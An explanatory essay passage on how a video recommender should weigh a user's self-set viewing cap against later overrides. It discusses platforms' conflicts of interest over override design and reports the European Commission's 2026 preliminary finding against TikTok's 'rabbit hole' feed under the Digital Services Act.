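**Weighting by the user's record** means judging a new override by how they felt about earlier ones. Suppose they were glad of two of their last ten overrides and regretted eight. By Sunday's standard, the next one is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 on average, so the recommender would refuse it. If they had been glad of four, it would be worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = +1, so the recommender would allow it. Either way, it would give the same answer every evening, even though evenings differ and the user knows which kind this one is.

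Ten ratings are also too few to rely on. A user who is glad of one override in five will still, by chance, be glad of four or more out of ten about 12 per cent of the time. And if someone's life changes, their record will reflect their old circumstances until they have added enough new ratings. The record is better suited to making suggestions. If the user is regularly glad to have carried on past the cap on Tuesdays, the app could offer a longer allowance for that day.

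A company could avoid much of the difficulty by letting users choose, when they set a cap, how it can be overridden, with a short delay as one option. Users would then have agreed in advance to what happens when they try to exceed the cap.

If a user sets a limit on Sunday and exceeds it by an hour on Tuesday, the recommender would still have to count that hour somehow. The limit is a reason not to count it as ordinary enthusiasm, but the user also chose to keep going, which is a reason not to count it as harm. The recommender could give the hour little weight until the user has rated it.

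### The company's interest in the answer

These rules assume that the company is trying to help, but it usually earns more when people keep watching. The company that supplies the feed also writes the prompt, sets the default and decides how hard the limit is to override.

The company can therefore influence the evidence about what users want. In the example, the user stops on an ordinary evening only if dismissing the limit takes more than 1 unit of hassle. If the company sets the hassle at half a unit, the user overrides the limit every evening, and the company can cite the overrides as proof that the user never wanted the limit. If it sets the hassle at 2 units, the same user, with the same preferences, stops on four evenings out of five.

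The company's choice of default has a similar effect, as the testimony about Take a Break suggested. A company that wants to protect its viewing figures might also use the argument that nobody can say which self is right to justify continuing to train its recommender on viewing time. That would misuse the argument, because Bernheim and Rangel's approach gives Tuesday's choice no priority over Sunday's.

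The maker of a blocking app also has a stake, because it benefits if people believe they need strict limits. Phone makers could enforce limits on other companies' apps, but they may have conflicts of interest too, as Google does because it owns both Android and YouTube. Companies would help by testing several override designs on randomly chosen users and publishing the results, including how people felt the next day. Outsiders could then see whether a company had chosen the design that suited its users or the one that kept them watching.

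### The European Commission's finding on TikTok

European regulators have raised a related problem with how TikTok chooses videos. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok over the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommender, according to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed shows, which the Commission considers harmful when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image.

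Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the finding is based on two articles of the Digital Services Act. Article 34 requires platforms to diligently assess the risks their design creates, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks. The Commission thinks TikTok fell short on both.

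TikTok users can already press a "not interested" button, but the European Commission believes that it stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). The Commission's explanation is that the algorithm puts users' viewing time "over their choice to see less of certain content" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds*). Regulators want TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time and make its controls more accessible (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

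Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. Martin reports that they focused on legal videos that followed TikTok's rules, because they were concerned about repetition. One official said the investigation was "addressing a business model" built on engagement, so the Commission evidently sees the conflict of interest as part of the problem.

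TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresented its platform's architecture and its commitment to safety. It also said it gives users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience". TikTok can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

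Some campaigners and regulators want to go further. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) draws on Amnesty International's research and calls for feeds built by default on preferences users have expressly signalled. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would stop platforms from relying only on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

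The November finding is about what people watch, so it applies to time limits only by extension. In its February finding, the Commission dealt with time limits more directly but did not address how a recommender should weigh a limit against an override.

By extension, the November finding suggests that a recommender should not take the extra hour on Tuesday as a sign that the user wants more of the same, because that hour is viewing time. The finding gives less guidance on whether to follow the cap or the override. Someone who presses "not interested" has stated one wish, which the recommender can compare with their viewing time. But the user who set a cap on Sunday and overrode it on Tuesday stated a wish both times, so prioritizing explicit preferences doesn't determine which one the app should follow.
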